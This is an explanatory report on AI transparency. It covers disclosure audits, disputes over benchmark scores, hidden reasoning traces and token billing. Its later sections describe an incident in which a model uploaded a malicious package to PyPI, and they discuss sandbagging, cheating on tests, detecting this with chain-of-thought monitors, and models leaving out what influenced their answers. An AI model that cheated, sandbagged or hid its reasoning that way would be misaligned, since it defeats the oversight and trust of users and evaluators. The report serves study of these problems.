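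University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the announcement from February 2026, gives a total of 198 empty entries, while the current version of the paper gives 227. The figures of four, 25 and 23 are the same in both. The researchers gave developers four weeks to comment and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

The researchers deliberately gave no credit for the system cards of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models that most of the agents run on. A test of the model alone does not cover the tools, memory and permissions that the agent adds, even if a developer might consider the count unfair. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, works through whole tasks with little chance for the user to step in. In 2025 security researchers showed that a malicious web page could feed it commands. Comet users could not have learned of this risk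 from a system card for the underlying model, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

The objection is stronger for business platforms, where the customer assembles the agent and decides what it may do. HubSpot, for example, cannot test every agent its customers build, but it could say more about the tests it did commission. It reports that an outside firm carried out penetration testing, an attempt to break into the system, but gives neither the method nor the results.

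### The settings behind 50,461 scores

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) studied scores instead of companies. As part of a project to build a shared reporting format, they gathered 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They matched names across sources, since one source may call a model "gpt-4" and another "gpt-4-0613". They then sorted the results into 50,461 records, each for one model on one benchmark under one scoring rule.

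The audit checked whether each record included a few basic settings. Every record needed a temperature and an output limit, and records of agent tests also needed a description of the harness, the plan for the test and the limits on the run. Of the 50,461 records, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of these. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No record of an agent test included the plan or the limits on the run.

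The database held results from both the developer and a third party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, third parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields for these results, while developers had filled in 0.0%.

That zero looks suspicious, and may partly reflect how the results were collected. They came from automatic converters, copies of online leaderboards and community contributions. A converter for standard testing software can import the test settings along with the scores, but someone who copies a table from a launch announcement may miss settings given in the footnotes. Reuel and colleagues accept that a field may be empty because nobody captured the information. They also argue that the gaps are in the public record itself, so any platform using the same sources would have them. That may be true of the leaderboards and databases, but finding out whether the developers'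 own documents contain the missing information would require reading them for the 180 pairs.

Another figure from the audit shows how gaps in data collection can look like missing documentation. The researchers checked each benchmark's documentation for 28 fields, including its goals and known limits. The median benchmark had 10.7% of them, or about three. But many of those fields came mainly from benchmark cards, and the database had matching cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably had no card in the database, regardless of what its creators had published.

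The settings also differ in how much they matter. Omitting the temperature may do little harm on a test like GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI saw no clear effect from changing it, but omitting the harness description can make an agent's score almost impossible to interpret. A record could also pass the audit without stating the reasoning effort, because that is not one of the basic fields. The 96.5% figure is therefore the share of scores that a stranger could not rerun from the database alone, not the share that mislead people.

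### When two testers disagree

Only one party, usually an outside tester rather than the developer, had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of models and benchmarks. Results reported only by the developer made up 15.1% on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. The agent figure is the most troubling because agent scores depend so heavily on the harness.

The database also contained 181 groups of results in which several organisations had scored the same model by the same measure. In 94 of those groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%. The share was only 7.2% among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, so it depends heavily on which results are counted. The 181 groups are also a tiny, non-random part of the database, since people tend to retest models that interest them.

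The 5% threshold ignores sampling error, which is large on short benchmarks. Suppose the threshold means five percentage points and two testers run the same model with identical settings. If the model has a 77% chance of getting each question right, their scores will differ by chance alone. On a benchmark of n questions, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.77 × 0.23 / n).

| Questions in the benchmark | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a gap above five points |
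|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.9 points | about 65% |
| 198 (as in GPQA Diamond) | 4.2 points | about 25% |
| 500 | 2.7 points | about 6% |
| 2,000 | 1.3 points | under 0.1% |

In practice, questions vary in difficulty and both testers use the same ones, so chance would produce smaller gaps than these. Unless most of the 181 groups involve very short benchmarks, chance cannot account for all 94 disagreements. Different settings are the obvious explanation for the rest, but the database cannot confirm this because the settings are missing. Individual disputes in which someone traced a gap to its cause provide better evidence.

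### Ninety-seven labels for the same kind of information

Information that developers publish can still be hard to find. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. Some of this variation arises because some cards cover subjects that others leave out. But anyone comparing a hundred cards on one topic must first work out where each developer put it, and a search program can easily miss a section and record the information as missing.

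Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models read the public documents for each of 50 AI models and vote on whether each topic was covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. The process cost less than $3 in total. xAI scored about 80%, among the highest of the developers, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave it 14 out of 100.

Several differences could explain this. The index team scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed a later card, for Grok 4.1. Their scoring gave 45% of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks, and none to many subjects in the index, such as the cost of the model or the number of its users. The language models may also have given scores that were too high. xAI and its critics could each truthfully quote a different figure.

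Human scorers have to use judgement too. For example, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no developer covers all five of its indicators on monitoring reasoning traces, but it defines only the lowest and highest scores on its scale from 1 to 5.

### Whether the disclosures are true, and useful to whom

A point in an index records that a company made a statement, not that the statement is true. The company Writer earned a point for reporting that its model cost about $7 million to $8 million, and the scorers' only evidence for that figure was Writer's own report.

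A true statement may also describe a different model from the one customers get. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that sell access to their models over the internet. Seven publish safety figures, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering customers is the one in the safety report. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times. One person did the scoring, which is a weakness. However, the researchers looked for counterexamples to each finding of zero, so those findings are more credible than if they rested on a single search. The paper also finds that six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outsiders from testing the models.

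A disclosure's usefulness depends on the reader. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, want companies to ask whom a disclosure is for and what decision it would inform. An index that gives every indicator one point cannot take this into account. IBM's score of 95, the highest on record, does not include the point for train-test overlap, so it does not help a buyer who worries that IBM's Granite model memorised its test questions. Another company could gain three points by publishing its organisation chart, its water use and its plans for future models, but a law firm choosing between two models would still not know how many attempts each one had at the test.

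## Cases in which undisclosed methods changed what a result meant

In several disputes since late 2024, an outsider noticed something odd and traced it to a cause, showing that people had misread a score because test settings were missing. An audit that counts missing settings cannot show this. The disputes are a poor guide to how often such misreadings happen, because they become public when the model is famous and somebody checks, and nobody writes about the launches where the numbers held up.

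Honest testers often choose different settings, so a gap between two scores does not prove deception. A company deceives readers only if it knows they will misinterpret a score and lets them do so.

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs it, turns the votes into chess-style ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, reproduced on programmer Simon Willison's blog, advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version".

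Meta did not make clear that it had tuned the experimental version of Maverick on LMArena to appeal to human voters, or that the Maverick it offered for download was a different model. After users complained, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, and promised to update its own rules (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also tested the downloadable version, which lost to several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AINews reports.

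Meta replied that it experiments with many variants, and it denied artificially boosting its scores. In Meta's defence, the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and the entry's name included the word "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But in January 2026 Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to found a company and was critical of Meta's AI operation. Still, he was a senior insider describing a deliberate choice, which is better evidence of intent than any gap between scores.

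### Private tests and the best of many variants

Meta had also tested many more models on the LMArena leaderboard than it published. LMArena presents its ratings as a scientific comparison, but visitors in early 2025 could not see how many unreleased variants a company had tested before choosing one, and they would have assumed that each company had entered only one model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed the scale of this private testing using a sample of contests collected between January and March 2025. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that read images had another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after LMArena seemed to be showing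 Cohere's model to voters unusually rarely.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test of what a company could gain by privately entering several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best score. The same Cohere model, entered twice under different names, got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

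LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also promised that a future version of the policy would state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing version did not. It attributed the gap between the identical models' ratings to statistical noise, because their margins of error overlapped.

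Noise in the measurements makes selective publication a problem, because a company that can measure the same model several times and publish only the best result will tend to publish a lucky one.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each measured rating differs from the true one by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. That figure is realistic because the identical models had margins of about ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11 if they are 95% intervals. If Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is less than x standard deviations above zero, then the probability that all ten errors are below that level is Φ(x)¹⁰, which equals one half when x is about 1.5. So half the time, the best of the ten ratings is at least 15 points too high. The average overstatement is 15.4 points.

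| Equally good variants tested | Expected overstatement of the best rating | After as many fresh votes again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points | 7.7 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points | 11.2 points |

The last column reflects LMArena's best argument, that voting continues after release. New votes don't tend to favour the chosen variant, so they dilute the early votes that favoured it by luck. LMArena calculated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as more votes arrive. The simple model above gives about 14 points for the same case, so the claim is believable.

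LMArena also argued that private testing helps developers find their best models, which is true when the variants differ in quality. If the variants' true ratings and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer of ten will score about 22 points above the group's average. About 11 of those points reflect a better model, and the other 11 are luck, so the published rating is about 11 points too high.

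The estimated gain of about 100 points, the largest number in the dispute, deserves the least weight. Singh and colleagues give that figure for ten variants in one passage of their paper, but about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena complained that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. A 100-point gain from ten variants would require their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65, far more than measurement error could produce. Only Meta and LMArena know how Meta's 27 variants scored, so nobody else can calculate what Meta gained.

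Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private result permanently. LMArena offered the smaller change of marking a published rating "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes if the developer tests more than ten models in parallel. A developer that tests exactly ten would avoid the label. Publishing the number of variants next to each rating would take almost no effort and let readers correct for the extra testing.

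### o3 and the benchmark that OpenAI paid for

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. No other model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch AI had built the benchmark, and many people believed Epoch kept the questions and answers from all developers.

OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The version of the FrontierMath paper released that day thanked OpenAI for its support but did not mention its access. The access became widely known through a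 LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which complained that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying.

Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied under the post that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Besiroglu also pointed to a safeguard, a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing that set, so no one could yet have used it to confirm the 25%.

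No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Glazer believed the score was legitimate. But access can help a developer even if it doesn't train on the answers. Testing many versions of a model on the same problems and keeping the best one biases the score upward, just as choosing among variants does on Chatbot Arena. Rival developers could not select versions this way because they could not run the problems whenever they liked.

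OpenAI also did not fully explain how o3 had achieved its score. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said in the launch broadcast that o3 had passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used an unusually large amount of computation on each problem. Chen did not say how much, or how OpenAI had picked the final answers. OpenAI's chart also showed a lower score of 10% or less. Months later, Glazer wrote that Epoch still did not know what the higher scores for o3 and the smaller o3-mini meant. They might have involved extra computing power, tools, or a majority vote among many attempts.

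In April 2025, Epoch AI tested OpenAI's newly released o3 on FrontierMath and got about 10%, a lower score than OpenAI had reported. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing power, or a different selection of problems (OpenAI used 180 and Epoch used 290).

The change of problems probably explains only part of the difference in scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If Epoch's larger set included all of the earlier problems, those 45 would give o3 a score of 15.5% even if it failed every new problem. If ten of those 45 were among the problems that Epoch had since made public and left out of its test, the score would still be about 12%.

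OpenAI gave another reason in its reply. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said that the released model was more efficient and better suited to real-world use than the one demonstrated, as Candid.Technology reports. OpenAI also confirmed to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, that the two were different models and that customers could not get as much computing power as the demonstration had used, according to the foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). On ARC-AGI-1, the model demonstrated in December had scored 76% and 88%, while the released one scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium.

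ARC Prize had handled the December results from the same model and launch much better. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gave both scores, stated that the higher one used 172 times as much computing power, and disclosed that o3 had trained on the benchmark's public training set. Readers could see in December that the top score was not what an ordinary customer would get.

The evidence on FrontierMath fits an unexplained difference in test settings better than a made-up score. OpenAI published the lower score, and Chen mentioned that the higher one used heavy computing. The secrecy about funding is harder to excuse, because Epoch has confirmed that its contract required the secrecy.

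Errors in the benchmark also make the old scores less useful. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI could not have disclosed those errors in 2024, since apparently nobody knew how many there were. Epoch now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Astra's moving scores

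OpenAI changed the hallucination rates it had published for its models within hours of launching GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. These rates measure how often a model makes false statements in OpenAI's internal test. The announcement first gave Astra's rate as 4.2%. By early evening the figure was 2%, and a day later it was 4.2% again. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

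OpenAI did not tell readers what had changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found the differences by comparing archived copies of the page. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%.

OpenAI replied that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. It said the corrections were meant to give its "best estimate of available model performance". Some of them helped its competitor, raising the scores of two Anthropic models by between one and two points on a healthcare benchmark. The corrections' mixed effects and the quick reversals look more like a disorganised launch than a plan to mislead. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini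 that late changes are common, but he wanted companies to report what they had changed.

According to Epoch, the top tier of FrontierMath has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. All of the percentages above match a whole number of problems, and Fable's fall of almost ten points amounts to four problems. At a true accuracy of 83%, the standard error of a single run is about six points, so two runs of the same model could easily differ by as much as Fable's scores did. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but readers still can't tell which run each number came from or who conducted it.

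Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for the hallucination rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's system card does not even give the number of test items. With 200 items, chance could easily produce both 4.2% and 2%. With 5,000, the difference would almost certainly mean that something about the test or the model had changed. The rates for Astra and Sol fell and recovered together, which points to a change in the test or its scoring.

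### Models that arrived before their documents

Outsiders had a published result to question in all of these cases, but for some models they had no safety document to read at launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, while claiming that it beat competitors on benchmarks by "meaningful margins". On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the omission appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

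A six-page model card followed on 16 April, and one governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) sets out the company's policy of publishing a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available and treating the model as a preview until then. This policy explains the delay but does little to justify it, because the public could already use the model. Fortune (2025) reported that in August, British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments".

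In April 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models, particularly at programming, but it published no system card. A spokesperson told reporters that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", so it would not get one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). A company could reasonably publish less about a model that adds no new dangers. But OpenAI decided for itself which models counted as frontier models, and without a report outsiders had little basis for checking the decision.

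xAI's documentation was thin for longer. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok with extensive model card documentation, more than a year after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI had published a card for Grok 4.1 in between, so the remark concerns how much the earlier documents covered and does not mean that none existed.

Without a model card, readers could not weigh the company's claims against its safety tests while deciding whether to use the model, and a card published three weeks later cannot restore that chance. This differs from a misleading score, which gives readers a false number.

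By 2026 the major developers usually published some documentation, but it varied widely. The system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected average about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's are the longest on average. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index by the same group, lists OpenAI's longest card, for Astra, at about 28,000 words. Developers report anywhere from a handful to dozens of numerical tests. Some concentrate on capability benchmarks, while others give more space to safety tests or the release decision.

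Length is a bad measure of disclosure. Astra's card is as long as a short book but omits the number of items in the hallucination test. It can also be hard to tell whether a card was published on time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists documents for many Gemini models, but gives only the date Google last updated each card. A reader who wants to know whether a card was available on launch day has to look for an archived copy, as Forlini did with Astra's scores.

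## Hidden reasoning: what experiments and measurements show

An outsider who doubts a benchmark score can often rerun the test, as Epoch AI did with o3. But if the developer hides the reasoning trace, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do, a rerun does not show how the model reached its answers.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model writes out its working before its answer, so it can use the results of earlier steps in later ones. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model writes that dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, that dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and that 21 divides 147 exactly. It then gives its answer, 21.

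Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason before answering. This method scores a model's attempts and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, o1 learned this way to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and switch approach when one failed. A reasoning trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, much of it false starts.

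### What users receive

Programmers who pay to use OpenAI's models can see how many reasoning tokens a model used and request a summary, but OpenAI's *Reasoning models* confirms that the company does not expose the tokens themselves. Google also returns only summaries. Anthropic's newest models return no reasoning text by default, which lets the answer start sooner. Programmers can change the setting to get a summary written by a different model, but no setting returns the raw reasoning, and several of the models may refuse to repeat it in the answer if asked.

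*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the monitoring features that AI companies offer, recorded in May 2026 an Anthropic mode that returned the full text of a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's current guide, no mode does this. The survey may have misread the "enabled" setting, which turns reasoning on, as one that displays it.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the reasoning traces of several Claude models were about five times as long as the summaries. Anthropic maintains that its summaries preserve the key ideas, and a programmer looking for a bug may prefer a summary to the full trace. But an evaluator may be looking for the one sentence in which a model decides to cheat, and can't be sure that the summary includes it.

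Other developers do publish traces. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains that the company returns the chain of thought itself in a separate field from the answer.

### Why OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1

When it released o1 in September 2024, OpenAI attributed the decision to user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace.

One of OpenAI's arguments for hiding the reasoning trace concerned monitoring. To catch a model planning to manipulate a user, a company needs the model to write freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the trace to follow its policies or please users. But a trace without that training may contain objectionable text, which OpenAI did not want to show users. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages and tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

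The competitive argument for hiding traces is that a rival can collect a model's outputs and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Traces are especially useful for this because they show the working as well as the result. DeepSeek took the opposite position and, in its 2025 documentation, invited users to "view, display, and distill" the traces. It had less to protect because it also released model weights, and anyone who runs a model on their own computers can read everything it generates.

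Neither argument justifies hiding traces from everyone. An evaluator can sign a contract not to train on them, and some outside evaluators have received raw traces. The monitoring argument also depends on the company's restraint in training, which outsiders cannot observe.

Later explanations have been shorter. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* attributes the use of summaries to "safety", and Anthropic's guide attributes it to "preventing misuse". Both phrases could cover copying by rivals as well as danger to the public, and the case for secrecy is much stronger if the concern is danger to the public.

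### Paying for text the customer cannot read

All three companies charge for the whole trace. According to Google's documentation, the price depends on the full thoughts, even though customers receive only the summary. When o1 came out, Willison called this "a frustrating detail" in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

Hidden reasoning usually makes up most of the bill. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *CoIn* that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. If a developer charges $10 per million tokens and a model writes 5,000 hidden tokens and 500 visible ones, the customer pays $0.055, and 91% of that is for the hidden tokens.

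Two real examples have slightly lower ratios. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a word problem about a ship and reproduced the usage record in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*. OpenAI's guide includes a sample record for a different request.

| Request | Hidden tokens | Visible tokens | Cost at $10 per million | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
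| Invented example | 5,000 | 500 | $0.055 | 91% |
| Word problem, o4-mini | 2,624 | 326 | $0.030 | 89% |
| Sample in OpenAI's guide | 1,024 | 162 | $0.012 | 86% |

OpenAI warns that customers may pay for reasoning and get no answer if the model reaches its output limit while still working on the problem.

Charging for hidden tokens is fair in principle, because they take computing power to produce and improve the answer, but only the developer can count them. Wang and colleagues cite a test of o3 on ARC-AGI that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772, more than 60% of it for hidden reasoning. Overstating the hidden tokens by 30% would have added over $12,000 to the bill. This calculation shows how much a dishonest company could gain, not that OpenAI overcharged anyone.

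Even an accurate token count would not rule out token inflation, which *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) defines as increasing the number of hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. A model that checks simple sums ten times would fit this definition even if the developer published the trace and counted every token correctly. But customers could then see the waste and choose a less wordy model.

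### Counting tokens without reading them

CoIn is a proposed audit that would let a trusted third party check the number of hidden tokens while the developer keeps most of the text secret. It works as follows:

1. The developer cuts the trace into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It runs every token and every block through an embedding model, a program that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The auditor chooses the program so that the developer cannot tamper with it.
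2. The developer joins each token's numbers to those of its block to make a fingerprint. It puts the fingerprint through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if the fingerprint changes at all.
3. The developer combines the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single code remains. It gives this final code to the auditor, and from then on it cannot alter the set of tokens without being caught.
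4. A customer who doubts the bill picks some blocks at random, and some tokens within each. The developer hands over their fingerprints and the neighbouring codes needed to recalculate the final code. If the auditor gets a different result, the developer has changed something.
5. Two small neural networks check for padding. One estimates whether the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other whether the block has anything to do with the answer.
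6. If the scores are too low, the auditor checks more blocks, one at a time. If no check passes before the blocks run out, the auditor flags the bill, and the customer can ask to see the original reasoning.

The audit needs little text. In the example with 5,000 hidden tokens, it starts by default with six of the trace's 20 blocks (30%) and 10% of the tokens in each of those six, or about 150 tokens, 3% of the trace. The developer would pad the list of codes to 8,192, or 2¹³, so the auditor needs only 13 neighbouring codes to check each token.

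Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on DeepSeek-R1 traces that they had padded with random words, copied phrases and reasoning from other questions. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of padded traces on average when there were three fake tokens for every real one. At that rate, a customer would pay four times the correct price for reasoning. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, CoIn detected 40.1%.

Sun and colleagues point out that a company has less to gain from cheating on such a small scale. But 10% more hidden tokens would add half a cent to each request in the example, or $5,000 over a million requests, so a large customer would still care. If each audit has an independent 40.1% chance of catching the fraud, five audits would have about a 92% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.599⁵).

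False alarms would also accumulate. In separate tests, the two neural networks wrongly rejected about 12% and 17% of genuine samples. The full audit is less likely to reject an honest bill because the developer gets another chance with each new block, but a customer would still need to know how often honest bills fail before accusing anyone. Each false alarm would also force an honest developer to reveal the reasoning it wanted to protect.

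The audit works only if the developer takes part. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that even then, a dishonest developer can pass this and similar audits, because the developer supplies the evidence they check.

Wang and colleagues propose a method that requires less from the developer. They train a model on sample traces that the developer provides in advance, so that it can estimate the length of a reasoning trace from only the question and answer. On mathematics problems, 63.81% of the estimates were within 33% of the true length. For a trace of 5,000 tokens, that range is 3,350 to 6,650. The estimates are too imprecise to prove that a single bill is wrong, but they might reveal consistent overcharging across thousands of bills.

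### What an evaluator misses by seeing only answers

Hidden traces are a much more serious problem for testing than for billing. A model whose program passes every automatic check may have solved the problem, or it may have noticed which cases the checks cover and written code that works only for those. A wrong answer to a question about dangerous chemistry may be a real mistake, or the model may have worked out the right answer and decided not to give it, which researchers call sandbagging. A model may also behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. The final answer can look the same whichever explanation is true, but the trace may show which one is.

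One of Anthropic's reports on security incidents describes how Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Anthropic found that the model repeatedly stated in its trace that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Someone who saw only the upload would not have known about this stated belief. The belief does not excuse the model, and Anthropic treated the incident as serious misalignment, but it gives the company a specific fault to investigate.

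The best evidence on what traces add comes from OpenAI, which hides its models' traces. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In each one, a monitor model tries to work out something about another model's behaviour. OpenAI varied whether the monitor could read only the trace, only the actions and answers, or everything.

Some of the evaluations make one change to a task, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can identify why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify which method the model used. The rest use behaviour that the researchers can measure independently, such as cheating on a programming task, and test whether the monitor can detect it.

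Monitors that read a model's reasoning trace did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. They also improved more when given extra time to reason. Longer traces were easier to monitor, so a small model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger model's ability while being easier to check, though it uses more computing power.

OpenAI also tried asking the models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". This helped the monitors, but less so when the monitors could read only the replies and not the new reasoning behind them. An evaluator without access to traces therefore cannot make up for the missing reasoning by asking the model what it did.

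These results have limits. The models were hard to monitor on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The tests may also be unrealistic, and models may recognise them as tests. OpenAI later found an error in its measurements of sandbagging. The monitors had seemed to get worse late in one training run, but *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the drop to noise, because by then the model was hardly sandbagging and the test was counting ordinary mistakes as deliberate ones.

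OpenAI has a commercial interest in the safety of its models but not in showing that outsiders need the traces it withholds, which makes the main finding more credible. Secrecy also restricted the study's comparison with other companies, because OpenAI used models that gave access to their full traces, and the only Anthropic model among them was the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### What a trace can leave out

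OpenAI argued for monitoring o1 on the assumption that its reasoning trace would be "faithful and legible". A faithful trace reflects the computation that produced the answer, and several experiments show that traces can fail to do this.

A study published in January 2026 put hints into questions and tested, in more than 9,000 cases, whether 11 leading models mentioned the hints when explaining their reasoning. The models almost never mentioned them unprompted, but acknowledged noticing them when asked. Telling the models that someone was watching made no difference. Instructing them to report hints worked, but it lowered their accuracy and led them to report hints that did not exist. Hints that appealed to a user's preferences were the ones the models were most likely to follow and least likely to report.

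A model that is asked about a hint can reread the question and find it there, so answering yes doesn't prove that it detected the hint the first time. The false reports also suggest that models tend to give the answer that the instruction seems to call for. Either way, leaving the hint out of the explanation is a problem, because readers would not learn that it had affected the answer.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether a model's reasoning trace affects its answer. The researchers planted false thoughts in the trace, for example that the model should leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. In extreme versions, the planted reason was a hatred of humans. The planted thoughts shaped the answers, but the models did not disclose this when asked for their reasons, even though anyone reading the trace would have seen it.

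A model can also do useful work that doesn't show in its text. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, turned off the reasoning of 13 models and asked for immediate answers to arithmetic problems. They then repeated the test with filler before each answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler made several models more accurate, even though it was the same for every problem and so contained no information about any of them.

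| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | With filler | Four-digit multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The gains for Opus 4.5 are much too large to be chance. The filler tokens probably let the model do more internal computation before it answers. This cannot fully explain the effect, because in one experiment with Qwen, filler tokens helped even when the researchers prevented them from drawing on the question.

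Baherwani and colleagues also gave Opus 4.5 a second rule, which was to write "N/A" instead of the answer whenever the correct product is odd. With filler, the model did this for 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5% without it, and its other answers were no less accurate. Nothing in the text showed the model working out whether to apply the rule. It could follow the rule by checking only the last digit of each factor, since a product is odd only if both factors are odd. On two harder rules, filler made no significant difference.

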